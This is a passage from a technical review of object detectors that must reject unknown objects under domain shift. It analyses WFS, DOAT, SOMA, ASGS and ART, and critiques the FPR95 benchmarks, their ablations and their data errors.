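- It doesn't report what happens without the Mamba network, the graph network, the codebook or the recurrent generator.

The supplement's numbers are therefore not enough to show how much WFS improves on earlier generators, or which of its many parts produce the improvement. Separating the parts matters because much of the improvement in SR-VAE, DFDD and MPD came from parts other than the virtual unknowns.

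The five results differ by less than 1.5 points. That is smaller than the standard deviation of VOS in its own tests, and Wu and Deng give no variation for WFS, so the differences may well be due to chance. FPR95 changes by less than a point even though α varies a hundredfold in the table. This could mean that users needn't tune the weights carefully, or that the contrastive losses hardly matter. A run with α = 0 would distinguish the two explanations.

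Wu and Deng argue that λ should be larger than α because the uncertainty loss relates directly to the task. This is plausible, but λ is at least ten times larger than α in all five settings, so the experiment doesn't test it.

The supplement also shows unknown objects that the detector correctly flagged in unseen domains. The detector's FPR95 is 80%, so these can't be typical results at the threshold used for that metric.

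For open-set detection and the weather tests, Wu and Deng add WFS to three existing detectors. They keep the memory but replace the uncertainty loss with a binary classifier trained to output 1 for known objects and 0 for virtual unknowns. Better mAP at night would be useful evidence that the memory or the classifier helps with covariate shift, but it wouldn't show that the uncertainty score used for ODU-OD accepts cars at night.

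Wu and Deng measure mAP in new weather with one version of the method and the rejection of unknown objects in unseen domains with another. Testing whether a single detector can recognize a car in fog and also reject a deer in fog as unknown requires scoring both in the same test at the same threshold.

### Does background resemble an unknown object?

In the supplement, Wu and Deng visualised three examples in unseen domains. The memory-enhanced features responded to the objects, while the synthetic unknown features, oddly, responded mainly to the background.

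They consider this reasonable because, they argue, the background contains more varied visual information than the known objects do, and this variety helps to synthesise unknown features. They also deny that WFS merely divides the picture into object and background. In one of their examples, the unknown feature concentrates on the region around the feet, they say because feet are of little use for recognising the known object.

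This defence has some merit. The background of a training image can include unlabelled objects, such as the deer at the roadside or a traffic cone, so a generator that draws on it may pick up real unknown objects by accident. Even road surface and foliage supply textures that cars lack, and a deer, like them, lacks many of the features that make a car recognisable.

But the detector already has a "background" category, which it uses to discard most boxes on road, sky and grass before the uncertainty score matters. The remaining boxes look like objects, and the difficult decision is whether one contains a known object, such as a car, or an unknown one, such as a deer. Training the detector to tell cars from road may not help much with that.

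Experiments by Du and colleagues support this doubt. When they trained VOS on negative proposals (regions that match no labelled object), it did worse than the plain energy score. Negative proposals include pure background and fragments of known objects, such as feet, which is close to what Wu and Deng describe. The comparison isn't exact, because WFS transforms its features rather than copying background regions, and its networks differ from those in VOS. Still, given this result, anyone who claims that background is a good model of unknown objects needs to provide evidence.

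Background features could improve FPR95 without helping to detect any unknown objects. Suppose a detector draws 400 boxes on the unknown-object images, 300 on real objects and 100 on background. If it accepts all 300 object boxes as known and flags 80 of the background boxes as unknown, it accepts 320 of 400 boxes, for an FPR95 of 80%. These numbers are invented, but that FPR95 is about the level in the supplement. FPR95 can't rule out this possibility for WFS, and nobody has published a breakdown of its results by object and background boxes.

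In open-set detection, the same tendency would cause visible errors. Detectors with an "unknown" label often apply it to patches of background, and training on background-like unknowns might encourage this mistake. Known objects are also at risk in an unseen domain, because fog makes a car look more like its surroundings.

Heat maps won't resolve this, because they show where a feature responds but not which property of the background caused the response. *Dream-Box* (2025) describes a general drawback of synthesis in feature space: failures are harder to analyse because nobody can look at the training outliers. Dream-Box generates outliers as images instead. A more direct check for WFS would be to measure whether its virtual unknowns lie closer to the features of real unknown objects or to those of empty background. Another would be to train the same detector on features taken straight from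 the background and compare the results. If both versions performed equally well, the codebook, the imagination bank and the recurrent network would add complexity without improving on direct sampling of the background.

### Work since 2025

As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated WFS on the restyled images. Other groups have studied the same combination of shifts under different names and with different tests. The task in *ASGS* requires the detector to find the unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues combine domain and category shifts in ODOV, with their own benchmark, OD-LVIS, but their detector is open-vocabulary, meaning it receives the names of new categories as text. Results on either task can't be compared with an FPR95 on acrylic paintings.

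The closest follow-up is MR-DCoT, a 2026 method that Wu co-wrote and whose memory formula appears above. It addresses only covariate shift, and its training includes known objects whose appearance has changed, which the WFS training procedure leaves out.

MR-DCoT changes the features of each training image in two ways. A language model writes descriptions of other conditions, such as a drive on a rainy night, and CLIP's vectors for these texts steer the overall style of the features. A second network blurs the features that describe content and then restores them, guided by the same texts, which introduces local damage. Training then uses the annotated box around a car to extract one vector from the original features and one from the altered features. One loss pulls the altered vector towards a reference vector for "car" and away from those for other categories. Another reduces the squared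 distance between the altered and original vectors.

Zhang and colleagues justify the correction, the second half of this procedure, by criticizing methods that only simulate new domains. They argue that any finite set of simulated styles misses most real variation, and that a detector may overfit to the artificial styles and fail in a real new domain. The criticism applies to training, and WFS doesn't train on artificial styles. But it is also a good reason to distrust a test that consists of three artificial styles.

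MR-DCoT's correction can't simply be added to WFS, because the two methods treat unfamiliar features in opposite ways. MR-DCoT treats an unfamiliar feature as belonging to a known object and pulls it back, while WFS must allow for it belonging to an unknown object, such as a deer. MR-DCoT also estimates a radius for each category, the distance within which 95% of its source-domain features lie from their reference vector, but uses it only to define the category's normal range. One could use the radius to reject unknown objects, but a foggy car might lie outside it before correction, and a deer might lie inside it afterward.

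The conflict is clearest in how Wu's own methods treat blur. In DFDD, Wu and colleagues blur the features of a known car and train the detector to classify the result as unknown. In MR-DCoT, a blurred and partly restored car still counts as a car, and training penalises the network for classifying it as anything else. Each choice suits its own task, but a detector for ODU-OD would need to distinguish blur caused by the weather from blur caused by an unfamiliar object.

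## Separating appearance from object structure

In the methods so far, a single boundary has to accept a car in fog and reject a deer. In DOAT (short for "decompose and attribute"), Yuan and colleagues instead split the work, so that one part of the detector learns to tolerate changes in appearance while another detects signs that a region contains an object of any kind. DOAT extends the plain Deformable DETR whose failures they measured, trains on one labelled domain and generates no virtual unknowns.

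### Splitting features with a wavelet

DOAT assumes that the coarse, slowly varying part of a feature map carries the style of an image, and that the fine detail carries the structure of objects. It separates the two with a Haar wavelet, which works on blocks of four neighbouring cells. If a and b are the top two cells and c and d the bottom two, the wavelet computes

LL = (a + b + c + d)/2,

LH = (−a + b − c + d)/2,

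HL = (−a − b + c + d)/2,

HH = (a − b − c + d)/2.

LL is the low-frequency part. The other three are high-frequency parts and respond to differences between left and right, top and bottom, and the two diagonals. Together, the four parts hold the same information as the original cells. For example, a = (LL − LH − HL + HH)/2.

Suppose a vertical edge runs through a block, with 2 in both left cells and 6 in both right cells:

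| Version of the block | Left, right | LL | LH | HL, HH | High-frequency energy (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 6 | 8 | 4 | 0, 0 | 16 |
| 3 added to every cell | 5, 9 | 14 | 4 | 0, 0 | 16 |
| Contrast halved | 3, 5 | 8 | 2 | 0, 0 | 4 |

Adding a constant changes only LL, as DOAT's assumption requires. Halving the contrast leaves LL unchanged and cuts the high-frequency energy to a quarter. Fog tends to both add a constant and reduce contrast, so the high-frequency part is only partly protected from it.

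MPD, one of Wu and Deng's generators, separated style from content with a Fourier transform, in which each wave spans the whole feature map. DOAT instead uses wavelet values that each depend on only four cells, so DOAT can measure the detail inside a single box.

The evidence for the split comes from the feature plots described earlier. The low-frequency features of the three street datasets form separate clusters, while the high-frequency features overlap much more. Cityscapes and its foggy version show the same scenes, so the separation between their low-frequency features is good evidence that low frequencies carry appearance. The overlap is weaker evidence that high frequencies carry object structure, since features that carry little information would overlap too.

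### Mixing the styles of the source images

During training, DOAT changes the style of the low-frequency part and leaves the high-frequency part as it is. "Style" here means two numbers for each channel of the feature map, its mean μ and its standard deviation σ. DOAT removes the old values and puts in new ones:

new LL = σ_H · (LL − μ)/σ + μ_H.

The new values are weighted averages of K styles from the source images:

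μ_H = Σ W_k μ_k and σ_H = Σ W_k σ_k,

where the random weights W_k are positive and add up to 1.

For example, a channel with the values 6 and 10 has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. DOAT mixes this style, (8, 2), with another, (2, 1), using weights of ¼ and ¾, which gives a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.25. The two values become 2.25 and 4.75. The second value is still higher, so the channel keeps its spatial pattern.

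Most source images look fairly alike, so styles chosen at random would mostly be ordinary. DOAT instead uses farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the style farthest from those already chosen. For example, if the styles were points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and sampling started at 0, it would pick 10 next.

But a weighted average can't go beyond the range of the styles it combines. If a channel's mean lies between 2 and 8 in all the source images, no mixture will reach 10, even if foggy images would have a mean of 10. Yuan and colleagues regard this limit as an advantage because it keeps the styles realistic. It also means that if the source images show only clear days, the detector trains only on variations of clear days.

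The distribution of the weights also affects how much the mixtures vary. DOAT sets K to the number of channels, which might be 256, and draws weights that sum to one from a Dirichlet distribution. If all combinations of weights were equally likely, the mixtures would vary only about a sixteenth as much as the 256 styles themselves, and most would look close to average. A Dirichlet distribution that favours a few large weights would avoid this, but the paper doesn't specify which one DOAT uses.

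Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of changing the style. The table shows known-class mAP:

| Change during training | Foggy Cityscapes | Clipart1K | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest point sampling, low frequencies only (DOAT) | 38.28 | 23.56 | 13.53 |
| Farthest point sampling, all frequencies | 37.42 | 22.70 | 13.38 |
| Random interpolation between styles | 37.26 | 22.23 | 13.66 |
| Random perturbation | 36.45 | 21.58 | 13.12 |

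Random interpolation is slightly ahead of farthest point sampling on BDD100K, although the paper says farthest point sampling does better throughout. Elsewhere, farthest point sampling is ahead by about a point, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs. Limiting the change to low frequencies adds less than a point in every column, which is modest support for the method's central idea.

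### Scoring objects that nobody labelled

For each query q, DOAT splits the probability of category c into two factors:

p(c | q) = p(c | object, q) · p(object | q).

The second factor comes from an added objectness head. A deer should get a high objectness score but low scores for every known category, which makes it a candidate for the label "unknown". This head is difficult to train because treating every unlabelled region as "not an object" would train it to give deer low objectness scores.

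DOAT therefore computes a training target from two cues. One is the high-frequency energy inside the query's box, averaged over the box's cells and the scales of the feature map. Objects usually have outlines and local contrast, so they should have more of this energy than road or sky. The head also receives this energy as an input.

Brick walls and foliage have plenty of fine detail too, so the other cue is distance from known objects. DOAT keeps a single prototype, a running average of the queries that match annotated objects of any category. It scales the query and the prototype to length 1, measures the distance between them, and sets the target to

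s = exp(−distance/τ) · Ê,

where Ê is the normalised energy and τ is 1. Training then pushes the head's output p towards s with the usual two-way loss, −s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p), averaged over all queries. The paper doesn't define the normalisation, or how the energy, which has one value per channel, becomes the single number Ê.

### Does the score disfavour very unfamiliar objects?

It does. Yuan and colleagues describe the second cue as a measure of how far a query deviates from known objects, which might suggest that a larger deviation makes an unknown object easier to find. In the formula, the target falls as the distance grows. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the first factor ranges from 1 down to 0.14. Some invented cases show the effect:

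| Region | Angle from prototype | Energy Ê | Target s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20° | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Deer | 60° | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Sofa lying on the road | 90° | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Brick wall | 90° | 1.0 | 0.24 |

The deer's target is about half the car's, and the sofa's is lower still, although the sofa is just as much an object. The wall's target ends up higher than both the deer's and the sofa's. The distance term reduced the wall's target from 1.0 to 0.24, as intended, but it reduced the sofa's by the same proportion.

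The rule does suit an unknown object that lies among the known categories. In the earlier two-category example, VOS could not place a virtual unknown at the deer's position, halfway between "car" and "pedestrian". DOAT's prototype is an average over categories, so it would lie near the deer.

Removing the distance term lowers unknown recall from 34.92% to 28.95% on Clipart1K and from 10.16% to 6.95% on Foggy Cityscapes. But both tests favour the term, because some of the possible unknown categories resemble known ones. In the foggy test, trucks and buses are known and cars are unknown. On Clipart1K, the known categories include cats and cows, and the categories available as unknowns include dogs and horses. The foggy split with dissimilar unknown categories would be a better test, but Yuan and colleagues don't report this ablation for it.

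### Unknowns between the known categories

A related assumption underlies two methods that look for unknown objects with graphs. The older one, SOMA, comes from Li, Guo and Yuan (2023), in *Novel Scenes & Classes*. It starts from queries that match no annotated object, which may show unlabelled objects or plain background. For each such query, it forms triangles with two known category averages that lie far apart, such as "car" and "pedestrian". It scores each triangle by

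cos θ + |d₁ − d₂|/D,

where θ is the angle at the query between the directions to the two averages, d₁ and d₂ are its distances from them, and D is the distance between them. Low scores indicate a likely unknown object. With "car" at (0, 0) and "pedestrian" at (4, 0):

| Query | Position | cos θ | Difference in distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | (2, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Fragment of a car | (0.5, 0) | −1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
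| Wall | (2, 4) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

SOMA takes the five triangles with the lowest scores, averages the three corners of each, and trains the classifier to label the results "unknown". The reasoning is that something with features of both a car and a pedestrian probably has whatever objects have in common. The second term keeps out pieces of known objects. As in DOAT, a real object at the wall's position would count as background.

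The newer method, *ASGS* (adaptive subgraph searching), picks out likely unknown samples without assuming any particular distribution. It then searches for subgraphs, small groups of connected features, to capture relations among features. These relations should depend less on the domain than a single feature does. A contrastive loss also pulls the features of each known category closer together. This last step has some independent support, since NPOS's way of choosing outliers helped far more once its categories were compact.

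SOMA was designed for domain adaptation, and its other half learns from unlabelled images of the target domain. ASGS doesn't use these images. The comparisons below also test SOMA under this stricter setting, so they don't show its best performance.

### An "unknown" class without examples

Chen, Tang and colleagues, in *Activate and Reject* (2023), took another route. Their method, ART, gives the classifier an extra "unknown" output and trains it on known objects alone. If f_k is the raw score of category k, f_u the score of "unknown" and y the correct category, one of its losses is

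L_UA = −log [exp(f_u) / Σ_{k≠y} exp(f_k)].

The sum leaves out the correct category, so "unknown" only has to score higher than the incorrect categories. In effect, the classifier learns to label a car as "car", and to choose "unknown" if "car" is not an option.

Suppose a car on a clear day has raw scores of 5 for "car", 1 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "unknown". The loss is 0.69. Raising the "unknown" score to 3 lowers the loss to 0.13, and the probability of "car" only falls from 96% to 87%. The detector may now label an unfamiliar object "unknown" if the object has a weak score for every known category. It may also label a car in fog "unknown" if the car's score for "car" drops from 5 to 2 while the other scores stay the same.

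A second loss, which replaces the ordinary classification loss, divides the raw scores by a constant greater than 1 and penalises their overall size. This counteracts the growth in raw scores that pushed "car" towards 100% in the earlier example of a stretched feature vector.

ART then adjusts its predictions during use, as unlabelled test images arrive:

1. It finds the stored source features nearest to the new feature z and averages them.
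2. It looks for the known category whose source average is most similar to the result.
3. It repeats the comparison with running averages built up from the test images.
4. If both comparisons give the same category, it accepts that category and updates its running average μ to 0.3z + 0.7μ.
5. If they differ, it compares the averaged neighbours with another set of prototypes, which includes one for "unknown".

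This needs no rejection threshold or further training of the network. But it uses images from the new domain, which ODU-OD doesn't allow, so only the version without the test-time step qualifies.

Chen and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on VOC and tested it on three collections of drawings and paintings, with five known categories and "person" as the only unknown one. The table shows average precision for unknown objects, and AOSE in brackets:

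| Method | Clipart1K | Watercolor | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDet | 6.7 (300) | 19.3 (1,944) | 3.1 (744) |
| ART without test-time step | 4.9 (444) | 17.6 (1,398) | 4.6 (784) |
| ART, full | 10.2 (317) | 15.2 (944) | 9.1 (596) |

Averaged over the three, the full ART method beats OpenDet by 1.8 points (11.5 against 9.7), but without the test-time step it scores only 9.0. ART's advantage in finding unknown objects therefore depends on access to the new domain. The step doesn't always help, since on Watercolor it lowered average precision from 17.6 to 15.2, although it also reduced the number of people labelled as known objects.

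Its results on known objects are steadier. Without the test-time step, ART's average known-class mAP is 21.0, compared with 19.8 for OpenDet.

In image classification, too, most of ART's improvement comes from its test-time step. Chen and colleagues report an average H-score over four benchmarks, which is high only if accuracy is high on both known and unknown categories. The best earlier method that trains on source data alone scored 54.0. ART scored 55.2 with its training losses alone and 60.1 with the test-time step added, so the training losses contributed about a fifth of the improvement.

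These tests use only one unknown category, a very common one, so they provide little evidence about detecting unknown objects in general. The Clipart1K figures also can't be compared with those of DOAT and ASGS, because these tests measure precision rather than recall alone and use different categories.

### Clip art and foggy streets

DOAT, ASGS and SOMA share a benchmark. The next table shows results for detectors trained on VOC and tested on Clipart1K with six unknown categories. PROB estimates objectness from a Gaussian model of object features, and SS-OWFormer is another detector with an "unknown" label.

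| Method | Known-class mAP | Unknown recall | AOSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Deformable DETR | 18.34 | 0 | 4,567 |
| PROB | 12.12 | 24.66 | 3,091 |
| SS-OWFormer | 18.31 | 25.66 | 3,820 |
| SOMA | 15.20 | 26.64 | 3,966 |
| ASGS | 21.66 | 25.10 | 3,061 |
| DOAT | 23.56 | 34.92 | 2,450 |

DOAT leads on all three measures. Its recall is more than eight points above the next best, and the gap grows to over twelve with ten unknown categories (36.88 against SOMA's 24.27). Nobody reports the variation between runs, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. ASGS finds slightly fewer unknown objects than SOMA here but is better at recognising known ones.

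Yuan and colleagues leave ASGS out of their tables, which is odd because they cite it and several of them worked on it. Both papers report identical Clipart1K figures for the other methods they share, so it is reasonable to add ASGS to the table. ASGS does not outperform Yuan and colleagues' method on Clipart1K.

On Foggy Cityscapes the gains are smaller. With three unknown categories:

| Unknown categories | Known-class mAP: plain detector | Known-class mAP: DOAT | Unknown recall: best rival listed | Unknown recall: DOAT |
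|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the known ones | 37.69 | 42.68 | 2.88 (SS-OWFormer) | 4.67 |
| Similar to the known ones | 39.59 | 44.43 | 10.12 (PROB) | 10.62 |
| Rare | 52.01 | 52.80 | 9.33 (PROB) | 10.30 |
| Frequent | 30.68 | 38.28 | 8.64 (PROB) | 10.16 |

DOAT has the highest recall of the listed methods in all twelve foggy tests, including those with four and five unknown categories. But recall never exceeds 11.5%, so about nine in ten unknown objects still either get no adequate box or are labeled as a known class. DOAT's clearest advantage over PROB is on known objects. In the "similar" row, PROB finds almost as many unknown objects as DOAT, but its known-class mAP is only 25.67.

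DOAT doesn't always label the fewest unknown objects as known. With three rare unknown categories, it mislabels 501, compared with 438 for SS-OWFormer. In four of the 18 tests on fog, clip art and BDD100K, another method in Yuan and colleagues' tables has a lower AOSE.

The OpenDet row in the foggy results also looks wrong. Its unknown recall, wilderness impact and AOSE are identical for similar and frequent unknown categories, both with three categories and with four. Two different sets of objects are very unlikely to produce identical results, so this is probably a copying error. The error doesn't affect the comparison with PROB, which has the higher recall in those tests.

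### Which part does the work?

The ablation only partly supports the separation of roles that DOAT's name suggests, in which decomposition handles the new domain and attribution finds unknown objects. The foggy columns use the split with three frequent unknown categories, and the Clipart1K columns use six unknown categories.

| Version | Fog: known-class mAP | Fog: unknown recall | Clipart1K: known-class mAP | Clipart1K: unknown recall |
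|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Deformable DETR | 30.68 | 0.00 | 18.34 | 0.00 |
| Decomposition only | 34.21 | 0.01 | 19.26 | 0.00 |
| Attribution only | 34.64 | 7.43 | 20.12 | 30.28 |
| Full DOAT | 38.28 | 10.16 | 23.56 | 34.92 |

Removing objectness attribution reduces unknown recall to about zero. This drop is unsurprising because the remaining detector, like the plain one, has no way to find unknown objects.

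Without the wavelet decomposition, DOAT's recall on Clipart1K is still 30.28%, higher than that of SOMA, ASGS or any other method in the comparison. The objectness head therefore accounts for most of DOAT's recall there. The decomposition adds 4.6 points, a little more than half of DOAT's 8.3-point lead over SOMA. Its relative gain is larger in fog, where it raises recall from 7.43% to 10.16%.

The objectness target itself uses wavelet energy, and Yuan and colleagues don't explain how the version without decomposition computes it. They may have removed only the style mixing, in which case the test provides little evidence about the wavelet itself.

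More surprisingly, attribution alone improves known-class mAP slightly more than decomposition alone does, both in fog (4.0 points against 3.5) and on clip art (1.8 against 0.9). Finding objects by their outlines evidently also helps detect known objects in new domains. On Clipart1K, the two parts together add 5.2 points, almost twice the sum of their separate gains, so they work better together than as independent fixes for two kinds of shift.

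### Under 2% on BDD100K

The results are far worse when the detectors are trained on Cityscapes and tested on BDD100K, where no method reached 2% unknown recall. Yuan and colleagues tested DOAT in this setting only with unknown categories unlike the known ones. With three, four and five unknown categories, DOAT's unknown recall was 1.82%, 1.91% and 1.88%, compared with 1.83%, 1.78% and 1.88% for PROB and 1.81%, 1.81% and 1.88% for ASGS.

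Yuan and colleagues attribute the small gains to low light, motion blur and small objects, which leave little high-frequency detail for DOAT to use. This is plausible for DOAT, but methods that don't use wavelet energy do just as badly, so a loss of high-frequency detail can't be the whole explanation.

Low light is also a doubtful cause. DOAT follows the benchmark of Li and colleagues, which uses only the daytime part of BDD100K. The test therefore shouldn't contain night scenes, though daytime pictures can still be dim.

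The best check is to keep the dataset and change the categories. The supplement to *ASGS* does this, and the table combines its results with those for the original split:

| Known categories | Unknown categories | Unknown recall: ASGS | Unknown recall: PROB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, truck, bus | Person, motorcycle, train | 1.81 | 1.83 |
| Person, bicycle, bus | Car, truck, train | 6.81 | 7.12 |
| Person, car, rider | Bicycle, train, truck | 11.23 | 11.89 |
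| Motorcycle, truck, bus | Person, train, car | 8.21 | 8.12 |

Recall is four to six times higher in the other three rows. The rows use somewhat different images, because the benchmark removes pictures that contain categories outside each test. Still, dim or blurred images would affect all four rows, so they can't explain why only one falls below 2%.

Li and colleagues also removed the change of domain by training and testing on Cityscapes, with five unknown categories. In the split where only cars, trucks and buses were known, the four methods that can label objects "unknown" had a recall of 2.4% to 4.5%. Recall in this split was therefore very low even without a change of domain, and moving to BDD100K lowered it further.

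The likelier cause is the combination of known and unknown categories. A detector trained only on cars, trucks and buses has to detect people, who look very different. Both DOAT and SOMA favour candidates that share features with known objects, which would make them less likely to detect people.

Small size could still be part of the problem, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, since a distant pedestrian covers much less of the image than a car. The last row of the table, where people are also unknown, doesn't rule this out, because cars are unknown there as well and are very common in street scenes. The detectors may be finding the cars and still missing the people. Separate recall figures for each category and object size would show whether size is part of the problem.

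With three unknown categories, DOAT raises the mAP of known objects on BDD100K only from 13.24 to 13.58, compared with a gain of five points in fog with the same split. Its style mixing changes the mean and spread of feature channels, which may imitate thin fog fairly well, but mixing Cityscapes styles would not reproduce BDD100K's different streets and object sizes.

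## What the benchmarks measure and what they miss

The usual test for OOD object detection, which Du and colleagues introduced with VOS, assumes that the unknown-object images contain no known objects, so every box a detector draws on them must have a wrong label. These images therefore need no annotated boxes. The test also treats every box on the known-object test images as correct, so an evaluator can compute AUROC and FPR95 from two lists of scores without checking what any box contains.

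This makes the test easy to run, but it rewards some odd behaviour. In one example from Montoya and colleagues, a detector overlooks the camels in a picture and draws a "car" box where there is no car. If the score flags that box as unknown, the test records a success even though the detector missed the camels.

### Known objects among the unknowns

Du and colleagues checked their unknown-object images by hand, but Montoya and colleagues found 106 images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables and four with other known objects. The tables were easy to overlook because the original annotations often included only the cutlery, glasses and food on them.

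In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Changshun Wu (not the Wu who co-wrote WFS), He and colleagues (2025) counted detected objects instead of images and found that about 13% of the objects detected in "unknown" images belong to known categories. The study extends *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which dealt with YOLO, a family of fast detectors.

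If a detector correctly labels a car in one of these images, the test counts the label as an error. Suppose 13 of every 100 boxes show known objects and the score accepts 95% of them. Even a score that rejected every unknown object would then have an FPR95 of about 12%. VOS's 47.5% on VOC and COCO would fall to about 40% if the boxes showing known objects were removed. The true correction may be smaller, because 13% is the highest share Wu and colleagues report.

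They also found the reverse error, unlabelled camels and penguins in the known-object images, which makes the threshold too lenient. Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes on these images, 20 of them on such animals, and those 20 correctly get the lowest familiarity scores. FPR95 uses the threshold that accepts 95% of the boxes and rejects the other 50. Since 20 of the rejected boxes are the animals, only 30 of the 980 real known objects are rejected. The threshold therefore accepts about 97% of known objects instead of 95%, and more unknown objects pass with them.

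Both errors inflate FPR95, and they can penalise good detectors more than bad ones. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein documented this for image classification in *In or Out?* (2023). They inspected 400 random images from each of 12 sets of supposedly unknown images and found known objects in up to 59.5% of a set's sample. In one picture of a flying fox, a strong classifier recognised the oranges in the background, and the test counted this as a mistake. A weaker classifier predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the test counted this as a correct rejection.

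### Objects that never get a box

Montoya and colleagues counted the images that drop out of AUROC and FPR95 because the detector draws no box on them, for a plain Faster R-CNN and one trained with VOS:

| Training data | Unknown-object images | No box: plain detector | No box: VOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | OpenImages | 27% | 24% |
| VOC | COCO | 36% | 33% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 59% | 54% |
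| BDD100K | COCO | 45% | 40% |

The plain detector's FPR95 for BDD100K and OpenImages covers only about 41% of the images. The two detectors also draw boxes on different images, so their FPR95 values aren't measured on the same objects.

A detector can score better by ignoring unknown objects. Wu and colleagues count hallucinations, meaning boxes on unknown-object images that keep a known label. They fine-tuned detectors to treat objects that resemble the known ones as background, which reduced hallucinations by 91% for a YOLO model trained on BDD100K. But a detector that drew no boxes would have no hallucinations. Missing a deer may be worse for a driving system than labelling it "pedestrian", because the system would at least brake for a pedestrian.

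### Near, far and farther unknown objects

To fix the test, Montoya and colleagues removed the images with known objects and published the result as FindMeIfYouCan in June 2025. Its 7,767 images have annotated boxes, so researchers can count the objects a detector misses.

The benchmark for detectors trained on VOC includes new images and divides the unknown objects into two groups. The "near" sets contain objects that resemble VOC classes, such as zebras (horses), foxes (dogs), beds (sofas) and laptops (televisions). The "far" sets contain the rest. The unknown objects for detectors trained on BDD100K are labeled "farther" because their images are less similar to the training images, as measured by CLIP.

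They tested both versions of Faster R-CNN, a small YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a fast query-based detector. They combined these with about a dozen scores from four families:

- Output-based scores use only the class scores, as the energy score does.
- Feature-based scores measure how far an object's final feature vector lies from those of known objects.
- Mixed scores use both.
- Latent scores measure distance in an earlier layer.

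On average, the detectors found and correctly flagged about 14% of the near unknown objects. They did so for about 3% of the farther ones with output-based and mixed scores, and about 9% with the other two families of scores.

AUROC and FPR95 capture little of this, as the results for a plain Faster R-CNN with the energy score show. The last column is 100% minus the two columns before it. Its values are approximate, because they should be the same for every score but vary by a few points.

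| Unknown objects | AUROC | FPR95 | Labelled unknown | Labelled known | No adequate box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 86.5 | 45.5 | 24.8% | 16.0% | 59% |
| COCO, far | 82.3 | 56.2 | 9.9% | 9.8% | 80% |
| OpenImages, near | 81.5 | 57.9 | 15.2% | 18.1% | 67% |
| OpenImages, far | 81.8 | 52.6 | 6.6% | 5.8% | 88% |
| COCO, farther | 72.4 | 64.4 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95% |
| OpenImages, farther | 73.3 | 60.3 | 3.4% | 0.6% | 96% |

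On OpenImages, AUROC is almost the same for near and far unknowns, but the detector correctly flags more than twice as many of the near ones. In image classification, near unknowns are usually harder to identify, but a detector has to find the object first, which is easier if the object resembles a known one.

Near objects also get a known label more often, mainly because more of them get a box. On COCO, 39% of the near objects with a box and 50% of the far ones get a known label. On OpenImages the order reverses, with 54% of the near ones and 47% of the far ones. Similarity to known objects therefore clearly affects whether the detector finds an object, but has no consistent effect on whether the energy score then rejects it.

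Unknown precision, the share of boxes flagged as unknown that fall on an annotated unknown object, also drops on COCO, from 76% in the near set to 23% in the farther set. Most of the other flagged boxes in the farther set must be on background, badly placed or on objects nobody annotated. A low FPR95 on BDD100K can therefore come mostly from rejecting such boxes.

### Feature-based scores and a detector that knew COCO

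According to the study's appendix, RT-DETR started from a version trained on COCO, so it had already learned from labelled boxes of many categories that the test treats as unknown. This weakens the evidence from the 9% result that feature-based scores are better at finding very unfamiliar objects.

The average over three feature-based scores and both farther sets shows how much this matters:

| Detector | Farther unknown objects correctly flagged |
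|---|---|
| Plain Faster R-CNN | 2.4% |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS | 3.7% |
| RT-DETR | 19.9% |

The mean of the three is 8.7%, which accounts for the reported 9%. Without RT-DETR, the mean would be about 3%, no better than the average for output-based scores. RT-DETR also has a different design, so its earlier training may not explain the whole gap. But ODU-OD forbids training on labelled boxes of unknown categories, so the 9% is poor evidence about methods that follow its rules.

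### What VOS adds under the same score

Montoya and colleagues used the trained detectors that Du and colleagues had published, which allows a direct comparison of detectors with and without VOS. Both use the energy score here, and the arrows lead from the plain detector to the one trained with VOS:

| Unknown objects | FPR95 | Unknown recall | Labelled known |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 45.5 → 44.6 | 24.8 → 24.6 | 16.0 → 20.5 |
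| COCO, far | 56.2 → 44.9 | 9.9 → 11.3 | 9.8 → 9.6 |
| OpenImages, near | 57.9 → 60.0 | 15.2 → 12.8 | 18.1 → 22.3 |
| OpenImages, far | 52.6 → 49.1 | 6.6 → 7.1 | 5.8 → 6.3 |
| COCO, farther | 64.4 → 49.1 | 3.0 → 4.7 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| OpenImages, farther | 60.3 → 38.5 | 3.4 → 5.6 | 0.6 → 0.6 |

VOS helps most with the farther objects. With the near ones, it leaves FPR95 about the same and gives more of them a known label. GEN, which measures how evenly the class probabilities are spread, gives a similar pattern for FPR95, so the energy score isn't the cause. The comparison covers only one trained detector of each kind per dataset, and differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

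The benefit in the last row also looks much smaller once we count the objects the detector ignores. FPR95 falls by 22 points, which would be impressive in the usual test, but recall rises by only 2.2 points. VOS improves how the detector sorts boxes far more than how many objects it finds.

### Recognising the object or the dataset

Removing known objects from the unknown-object images does not fix a more basic problem, which is that the known and unknown test images come from different datasets. A score could separate them using differences between the datasets rather than the objects. These differences are largest when the known images come from BDD100K.

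The results for LaRD, the latent score in FindMeIfYouCan, fit this suspicion. In the plain Faster R-CNN, LaRD pools features from a layer of the network that proposes boxes. When the detector is trained on VOC, whose everyday photographs resemble the unknown-object images, LaRD is nearly useless, with an FPR95 between 82% and 89%. When the detector is trained on BDD100K, LaRD's FPR95 is 15.8% on COCO and 8.6% on OpenImages. On OpenImages, with the same training data, the energy score has an FPR95 of 60.3%, yet both scores correctly flag 3.4% of the annotated unknown objects.

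LaRD probably benefits from the difference between driving scenes and everyday photographs. But the unknown objects also differ more from BDD100K's categories than from VOC's, so these results don't show how much each difference helps.

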